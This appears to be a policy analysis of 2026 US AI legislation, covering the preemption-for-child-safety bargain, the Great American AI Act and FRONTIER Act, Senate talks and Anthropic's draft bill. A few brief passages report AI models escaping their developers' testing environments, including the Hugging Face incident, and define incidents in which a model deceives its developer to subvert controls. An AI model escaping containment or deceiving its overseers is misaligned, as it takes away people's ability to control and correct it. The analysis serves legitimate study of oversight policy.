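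At about the same time, Blackburn released a 291-page discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. It included the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and a bill on minors' use of chatbots. It also included audits for political bias, limits on who pays for data centres and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The draft would make developers liable for foreseeable harm caused by carelessness and set up federal evaluation of the most advanced systems.

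Covering all four Cs caused new disputes. Under Blackburn's draft, copying protected works to train AI without permission would not be fair use. The White House believed such training was lawful and wanted the courts to decide. Manatt thought the draft was unlikely to advance as written. The June package left out most of the draft, including the evaluation of advanced systems, the part closest to a core framework.

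### What each side offered in June 2026

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) showed that Blackburn and the White House each had something the other needed. The Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91–3 in July 2024, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, but the bill died in the House. Blackburn needed the White House because its support might persuade House Republicans to accept the bill. The White House had failed twice to get preemption through Congress and needed Blackburn, who had done more than any other Republican senator to stop it in 2025.

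The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would give online platforms a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors from features such as endless scrolling. The NO FAKES Act would let people sue over unauthorised AI copies of their voice or appearance. For age checks, the negotiators were considering the App Store Accountability Act, which would require app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor could download an app.

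The negotiators had not settled how much state law the package would override. Blackburn's office denied that the package would impose "blanket pre-emption" and described "subject-matter" preemption, under which states would lose power only over the topics in the package. Under that version, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would have survived, and frontier developers would have gained little relief from state safety duties.

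Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, reported that White House officials met with child-safety groups and outlined a broader set of five points, two of them about state AI laws. These included overriding state rules on age checks and parental consent for social media, and state laws on minors' use of chatbots. A White House official said the meeting was preliminary and the administration had no position on the proposals.

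The length of the preemption is also uncertain. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) gives three years, but Axios gives that period for a separate House bill by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, so the two proposals may have been confused.

### Objections to the trade

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted Congress to override state AI laws but opposed this trade. In *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, Loesel (2026) argued that platforms would suppress lawful speech to satisfy a vague duty of care, and that adults would have to prove their age even to download a weather app or a Bible app. Loesel also argued that the NO FAKES Act would give platforms an incentive to delete satire before reviewing it. Loesel wanted each bill to be judged on its own merits.

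These speech objections also raise a severability problem. If a court struck down the Kids Online Safety Act but left preemption in force, families would lose both the federal protections and the preempted state laws. Drafters can prevent this with a clause that ends preemption if a court strikes down the protections. Companies would probably resist this, because their relief from state law would then depend on the outcome of a lawsuit.

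Child-safety advocates mostly wanted the federal protections but distrusted the preemption. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that preemption should extend only as far as the federal law's protections. That rule is sensible but can be hard to apply, because a federal law that requires "reasonable care" covers many design features. A company could argue that such a law replaces almost every state law on children and technology, including stricter ones.

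Some advocates also wanted the package to include the GUARD Act, which restricts minors' use of chatbots, and the SCREEN Act, which requires age checks on pornography sites. A source told Mitchell that the SCREEN Act could win votes because Democrats would find it hard to oppose. A poll commissioned by one of the groups found that 81 percent of Americans supported age checks for pornography. But public support for a policy doesn't mean that legislators will accept it in exchange for preemption, and adding the SCREEN Act would have strengthened Loesel's objection.

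State officials would lose power under any version. In 2025, a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general warned that the moratorium would cancel state laws on deepfakes, rent-setting software and automated phone scams. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group, had counted at least 200 state laws the moratorium would have blocked. Subject-matter preemption would have threatened fewer of them. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states kept passing AI laws despite Trump's warnings. The longer negotiations lasted, the more state laws there were for a federal law to override.

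Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* calls preemption one of the industry's top federal priorities, but the provisions added to the package would affect companies unequally. The app-store bill would mostly burden Apple and Google. Google already supported the NO FAKES Act, which protects platforms from liability if they remove unauthorised copies. Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* reports that the administration met Apple, Google, Meta and xAI separately from the child-safety groups.

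### How the talks stalled

The House and Senate could not agree on the duty of care, the main thing the White House was offering Blackburn. The House left it out of its own child-safety package, which passed by 267 votes to 117 at the end of June, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already called the House version "dead in the Senate".

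Other senators tried to pass child-safety rules without agreeing to preemption in exchange. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported that Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had filed two such bills as amendments to the next defence bill. One dealt with sexual deepfakes, and the other would let victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material. If such measures can get into a must-pass bill on their own, their supporters have less reason to accept preemption.

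On July 20, Trump met Blackburn and Cruz but did not endorse the package. Cruz reportedly doubted its chances but was later reported to support it. By then, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left that year, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). Blackburn was also running for governor of Tennessee, and Duball noted that, if elected, she might propose the kind of state laws that her own package would override.

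In August, a Senate committee approved four child-safety proposals that set up a conflict with the House, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. By September, preemption was also part of a different bargain, a draft Senate bill on AI safety described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

No preemption statute had passed by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts of the previous year. In the proposed statement, the Federal Trade Commission argued that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency had no power to override state laws. Colorado had replaced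 its law with a weaker one in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Colorado's legislators had been arguing about the law since 2024.

According to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Democrats were due to control both chambers from January 2027. They will probably ask for more in return for preemption than Blackburn did. Trahan, for example, now wants a federal law to leave stricter state laws in place, which would give companies much less of the uniformity they have asked for.

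### Whether developers mind additions less when they want the bill

Meta is the clearest example of a company that seems to have changed its view of an added provision. It had opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, but Mitchell wrote that it had reportedly dropped its opposition to Blackburn's package because of preemption and the app-store bill. Either reason might have been enough. The app-store bill could help Meta even if every state law survived, because it could shift some responsibility for children's safety to Apple and Google.

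A company can support such a package without changing its opinion of the addition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Kids Online Safety Act would cost a company $12 million a year. If narrow preemption saved it $8 million in compliance with state laws, it would lose $4 million and would probably oppose the package. If broad preemption saved it $30 million, it would gain $18 million and would probably support the package. The talks were so difficult because broader preemption makes companies more willing to accept child-protection duties but child-safety groups less willing to accept the deal.

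TechNet's reaction to the 2025 compromise is weaker evidence. Its president welcomed the revised moratorium, including its exceptions, and praised "great progress" on AI regulation in Washington. But those exceptions would only have left some state laws in force, so TechNet did not have to accept any new federal duty.

Developers' positions do not always depend on such a trade. Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium even though it would have spared the company from state safety laws for a decade, and OpenAI supported California's child-safety bill SB 1119 without getting preemption in return.

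If a company calls child protection "policy creep" in a state safety bill, the drafter can ask whether it would accept the same provision in a federal bill that preempts state AI laws. A company that says yes may have a good reason, such as preferring one national rule to many state ones, but it can no longer argue that the provision is unworkable or that combining the subjects is wrong in principle.

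Some advocates treated Meta's change of position as a warning. One who had worked on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) told Mitchell that if Meta no longer opposed it, it was probably "a KOSA that I wouldn't want". That would be right if negotiators had weakened the duty of care to satisfy Meta. But Meta may have accepted the duty unchanged in return for preemption. In that case the child-protection rules could be as strong as before, and any loss to the advocates would come from the state laws that the package would override.

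## How broad to make a federal safety bill

While the White House was discussing child safety and preemption with Senator Blackburn, other members of Congress were writing bills on catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft in June 2026 that also covered layoffs, cybersecurity and AI education. Seven weeks later they introduced a much shorter bill that kept only the rules for frontier developers. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune tried to agree on a bill about biological and nuclear threats. Anthropic was circulating its own draft in October. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

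| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue, with most duties above $500 million | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties as revenue and AI spending rise | Developers of the most advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Core duties | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, emergency orders | Duty of care, power to block a release | Safety framework, incident reports, suspension by a court |
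| Additions that support the core | Licensed audits, whistleblower protection | Yearly audits, licensed assessments of the largest developers | Testing, by whom is disputed | Registered evaluators, whistleblower protection |
| Additions on other subjects | Layoff notices, a cybersecurity law, a content-moderation study, research and education bills | None | None reported | None reported |
| Preemption | State laws on developing AI models, for three years | State rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no stated end | Yes, details unsettled | Some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
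| Supporters | Six House members from both parties | The same six | The three negotiators; OpenAI pressed for a federal law | Anthropic |
| Opponents | House Democrats' AI commission and several safety groups | Critics of preemption | Cantwell and some safety groups; Anthropic disputed some terms | Several safety advocates |
| Status | Never introduced | Pending in committee | On hold in late October | Never introduced |

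### What the Great American AI Act contained

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act for comment on June 4. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), only the first of the bill's four titles regulates frontier developers. The others deal with the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation.

The bill's core closely followed the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers would still have to publish a report on each new model and notify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, of critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the bill defined these incidents more broadly than the states did, because an incident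 would not need to have caused harm. But the definition left out cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which the state laws include.

The draft set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and counted each day as a separate violation, so a company that went 30 days without publishing a framework could owe $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thought this might still be less strict than the state laws, because those laws don't clearly stop a state from penalising several violations on the same day. For one long-running violation, though, the federal penalty would probably be higher.

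The draft's audits went further than those in Illinois, which check only compliance. Every six months, a licensed "independent verification organization" would check whether a large developer had obeyed the law and whether its safety measures were adequate.

The table below applies the earlier tests for additions to the draft's main provisions.

| Provision | Same risk? | Who has to comply? | Core or addition |
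|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, model reports, incident reports and penalties | Yes | Frontier developers | Core |
| Licensed audits | Yes | Large frontier developers | Addition that strengthens the core |
| Whistleblower protection | In part, covers any violation of federal AI law | AI companies | Addition that partly strengthens the core |
| Preemption | It adds no protection | States | Addition |
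| Extension of a cybersecurity law | In part | Nobody, it protects companies that share information | Addition |
| Federal testbeds and voluntary model testing | In part | Nobody | Addition |
| Notices of AI-related layoffs | No | Employers in any industry | Addition |
| Study of content moderation | No | The Commerce Department | Addition |
| AI education, research and data-centre cooling | No | Mostly federal agencies | Addition |

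None of the additions is policy creep by the strict definition, because they were all in the first published text and the sponsors never presented the draft as being only about catastrophic risk. Trahan said it was also meant to protect workers.

Many of the additions came from existing bills. DLA Piper lists twelve, on subjects from AI fraud to liquid cooling for data centres. One of them, the CREATE AI Act, would give researchers access to shared computing power, much as CalCompute would in California. Obernolte sponsored four of the twelve, and seven other legislators sponsored the rest.

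Including a colleague's bill is an easy way to give that colleague a reason to support yours, but it doesn't seem to have won public endorsements quickly. None of the seven other sponsors of the included bills was among the six House members who released the draft, though some of the seven might still have voted for it. The six do not appear to have said that they included the bills to win votes.

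The cybersecurity provision would have extended a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The law was due to expire at the end of September, so including the extension might have given Congress a deadline for passing the bill. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had already helped hold up a long-term renewal. The sponsors risked bringing that dispute into a debate about AI safety.

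The layoff provision would have created the most new duties outside the AI industry. An employer would have had to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor", estimate the share of job losses due to AI, and describe any retraining it had offered. Estimating that share could be very difficult for a company that was also losing customers. The provision would also have given employers with no connection to frontier AI a reason to lobby on the bill.

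The content-moderation study would have put no duty on companies. The commerce secretary would have examined how federal officials press AI companies about their models' outputs, and recommended ways for people to challenge unlawful censorship. Censorship is one of the four Cs, so the study may have been an easy concession to Republicans who cared about it.

### Objections to the draft

Preemption drew the strongest objections. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper notes that it defined development as anything a developer does before deployment. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI content. Neither law is about catastrophic risk, the subject of the federal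 safety duties, so the preemption was much broader than those duties.

The clause's limit to "development" could also be hard to apply. A state can require a chatbot to behave differently with children, which sounds like a rule about use. If the company has to retrain the model to comply, it could argue that the state is regulating development. The Future of Privacy Forum expected such disputes, although it considered the clause far narrower than the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025.

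The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the "current floor" of state legislation into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". He pointed out that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

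Steinhauser's argument would lead to a broader bill, because Congress would have to add protections to match all the state law it overrode. Congress could also meet his test by overriding less state law. A sponsor who wants a narrow safety bill should therefore keep its preemption narrow. Otherwise, groups whose state laws are at risk will reasonably ask for federal replacements.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI supported the draft's safety rules. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption of state law. NetChoice objected to the audits, which strengthen the bill's core safety rules, so removing the layoff notices or the education bills would not have satisfied the group.

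### How the FRONTIER Act narrowed the draft

On July 23, the same six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists nine sections, all about frontier developers, their auditors or the relationship with state law. The members dropped the layoff notices, the cybersecurity extension, the content-moderation study and the research and education bills.

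*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Scott Peters, a California Democrat, as saying that comments from researchers and advocates had helped produce a "targeted bill". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but wanted something that could "actually pass this Congress".

All six stayed after the additions were dropped, which suggests that something else had attracted them. But this is weak evidence about the other 429 House members, whose votes the additions might have been meant to win. The additions were also easy to drop because most were already separate bills that their supporters could still pursue.

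The sponsors also removed whistleblower protection, which weakened enforcement of the bill's core provisions. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially to the government. An employee could use that channel, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

The core became stronger in most other respects. The deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident now included a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, as well as any theft of model weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone was harmed. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but unlike SB 53 it would probably cover the escape that led to the Hugging Face hack that month. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned a model that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment when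 explaining her support.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also changed which companies have the heavier duties, by counting revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold, in addition to 10^26 operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Report on each new model, report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish a safety framework, register and have a yearly compliance audit |
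| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also have a licensed organisation assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The FRONTIER Act addresses an objection to the revenue tests in New York and California, which is that they exempt companies that spend heavily on AI but have little revenue. A company that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework under the Act, but the states would exempt it because its yearly revenue is below $500 million.

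However, fewer companies would face the more demanding audit. Under the June draft, every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed a licensed auditor to judge its safety measures. The FRONTIER Act would require this only of very large developers. According to an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the auditors of other large developers would not need a licence and would check only whether a company had followed its chosen framework.

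The licensed organisations would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is much harder than judging whether a company kept a promise, because it means weighing something like faster drug research against a small chance of mass death. The bill would protect these assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. That could attract more assessors to a new and risky business, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. The government could revoke the licence of an assessor that had approved a model with inadequate safeguards.

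A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply with a vague one. The official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the bill to cover those models.

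### Emergency orders

The most important new provision would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including one a company uses only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

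This power belongs in the core framework because it determines what the government can do once it has found a catastrophic risk. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent. The power is narrower than the release ban that New York's legislators gave up, because the risk must be "present or impending". But an order could take effect before anyone is hurt, which would be hard to achieve through a penalty for breaking a safety framework.

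Under the bill, only one federal official, a cabinet secretary, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from sudden decisions elsewhere in the administration, but a secretary who didn't want to act could leave a dangerous model in use.

### Preemption when states already have safety laws

The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's. According to the sponsors' summary, states could not impose new obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. But the summary gives no end date for the preemption, while the June draft's would have ended after three years unless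 Congress renewed it. A sponsor who calls preemption "narrower" should say whether it covers fewer subjects or lasts for less time.

The bill also has the same severability problem as the child-safety package, because nothing in it would end preemption if a court struck down the federal safety duties.

Preemption changes the earlier calculation of a bill's value, which treated failure as worth nothing. If a federal bill fails, the state laws remain. The expected value is then:

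V = p × F + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the chance that the bill becomes law, F is the combined value of the federal law and the state rules it leaves in place, and L is the value of the state laws if the bill fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing state laws are worth 0.5, and that a federal law overriding them would be worth 0.8 and has a 20 percent chance of passing. The bill's expected value is 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.56. A version that leaves the state laws in force might be worth 0.9 but have only a 10 percent chance of passing, for an expected value of 0.54. It would need at least a 15 percent chance to match the first version.

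If Bullock is right that a bill is net-negative, F is below L, and every vote the sponsor wins makes the expected result worse. With F at 0.45, the expected result is 0.50 if the sponsor does nothing, 0.49 if the bill has a 20 percent chance of passing, and 0.48 if it has a 40 percent chance. A sponsor therefore needs to establish that the federal law would be better than the state laws it replaces before adding anything to win votes for a preemptive bill.

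The case for the FRONTIER Act is good on emergency orders, incident reports and penalties. It is weaker on whistleblowers, although state protections for them might survive because the bill's preemption doesn't name that subject. The state laws are also improving. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that Newsom had signed SB 813, under which California will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models. The FRONTIER Act could override that requirement too, so a comparison with the state laws of July 2026 understates what the states could lose.

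The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce and shows no vote. The full June draft would probably have gone to more committees, because others handle labour and homeland security. Narrowing the bill reduced the number of chairs who could delay it, but the remaining chairs still did not act quickly.

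### The Senate talks

The Senate negotiations became more urgent in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people close to the talks saw the bill as the only one with a chance before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it within a week.

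Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the negotiations. Cruz described the aim as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Taken literally, that aim would have left out cyberattacks and models that escape human control, the two dangers in the Hugging Face incident. The bill therefore risked being too narrow to cover part of the problem that had led senators to negotiate.

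The duties under discussion were stronger than those in any state's frontier law. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026). The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had contained similar ideas.

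The negotiators disagreed about who would test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models, and proposed her own framework in October. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the legislation should go. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation, which gave Republican senators a reason to be cautious about any strong bill.

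The talks had stalled by September 29. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said the senators did not yet have an agreement, so a committee could not take up the bill before the November election. It would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

The talks appear to have resumed, because the senators were reportedly close to proposing a bill in October. According to an October 2026 Newsquawk bulletin relaying Punchbowl's reporting, disagreements with Anthropic then put the deal on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of AI systems. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions, court orders that could stop a company from acting.

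These disputes were over the strength and design of the bill's core provisions: who tests models, what developers must disclose and when the government can intervene. None of the reported obstacles was an unrelated addition like the June draft's layoff notices. Preemption may also have been an obstacle, since the Senate draft would have overridden state laws and Democrats had rejected other proposals for doing so. But narrowing the bill further would not have settled the disagreement about testing or injunctions.

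Other subjects may still have slowed the talks by taking up the committee's time. Before the August recess, Cruz cancelled a session at which the Commerce Committee could have amended and voted on AI legislation, because he wanted to focus on child safety. Putting child protection in separate bills protects the text of a safety bill, but a committee can still run out of time for both.

### Anthropic's narrow draft

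Anthropic's own proposal was close to the "clean" safety bill it had asked California for in 2024. The proposal covered safety frameworks, reports on new models, whistleblowers, incident reports and independent evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson called these "sensible policies" that Anthropic had supported since June.

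Safety advocates still considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because it made it harder for the government to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary's order to stop a model would take effect as soon as the company received it, and the company would then have to contest it. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If an emergency unfolded within hours, the judge's ruling could come too late.

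Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. Over the summer, export controls had shut down two of its most advanced models, after what Politico called a "whirlwind" of phone calls between officials and company executives. Court review would make a hasty or politically motivated shutdown less likely. Anthropic's position was also consistent with its 2024 objection to California's broad power to seek injunctions. A drafter could address both concerns by letting the secretary impose a very short suspension and requiring a judge's approval to extend it.

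The draft's rules for evaluators also drew criticism. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026) reports that they could certify themselves, without a licence. Bullock warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act's licences would not remove that pressure completely, since developers would still choose their assessors, but an overly lenient assessor could lose its business.

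Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic told lawmakers that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The Next Web did not report a similar promise about evaluators or the power to block a model.

The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan had many unrelated provisions but also demanding audits, while Anthropic's draft had hardly any unrelated provisions but, according to its critics, weak core provisions. The number of subjects in a bill is therefore a poor guide to how well it would control catastrophic risk. Legislators comparing two versions should check the duties and powers in each before counting the unrelated provisions.

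### Which proposals were still alive in December

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four proposals in the first table that a member has formally introduced. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Great American AI Act had absorbed separate bills, and it survives mainly through them and the FRONTIER Act. The Senate talks could still produce a bill in the lame-duck session that Cruz mentioned, but very little time remains.

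Several other senators had proposals that were also stuck, with no timetable for a vote. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described a planned bill by Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would require a way to shut AI systems down, and another by Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, that would ban superintelligence. A narrow bill can restrict developers far more than a broad one. Sanders's ban would cover a single subject, but it would restrict developers more than the whole June draft.

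The November election makes a bill like the FRONTIER Act more likely to return in a different form. If the new Democratic majorities leave stronger state laws in place, as Trahan now wants, they would remove the main objection to her earlier proposals. But developers would then have less reason to support the bill, so its sponsors may need to attract votes in other ways, perhaps with additions like those they dropped in July. Trump could veto the bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

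The new majority may also change where Congress discusses AI. LaCasse reported that House Democrats were preparing for a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. There is also a proposal for a Senate AI committee. Committees that already oversee AI may resist losing influence. A select committee can usually investigate but not send bills to the floor, so it could improve the evidence for a safety law without making one easier to pass.

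Some AI provisions could pass sooner as part of the annual defence bill. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had tried to use the bill to exempt AI companies from some competition law. Such an exemption might let rival developers agree on safety limits without risking a lawsuit, but they could also misuse it to restrict competition in other ways.

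Congress was also considering stricter export controls on AI chips for the defence bill in early December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). According to the newsletter *AI Tech Brief*, a House committee had earlier approved the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers report on their products and verify that nobody had diverted them. Chip controls fit a defence bill much better than layoff notices or child protection would, because their supporters present them as a matter of national security. The controls could limit who can train a frontier model abroad, but they would not require an American developer to write a safety framework, report an incident or submit to an audit.
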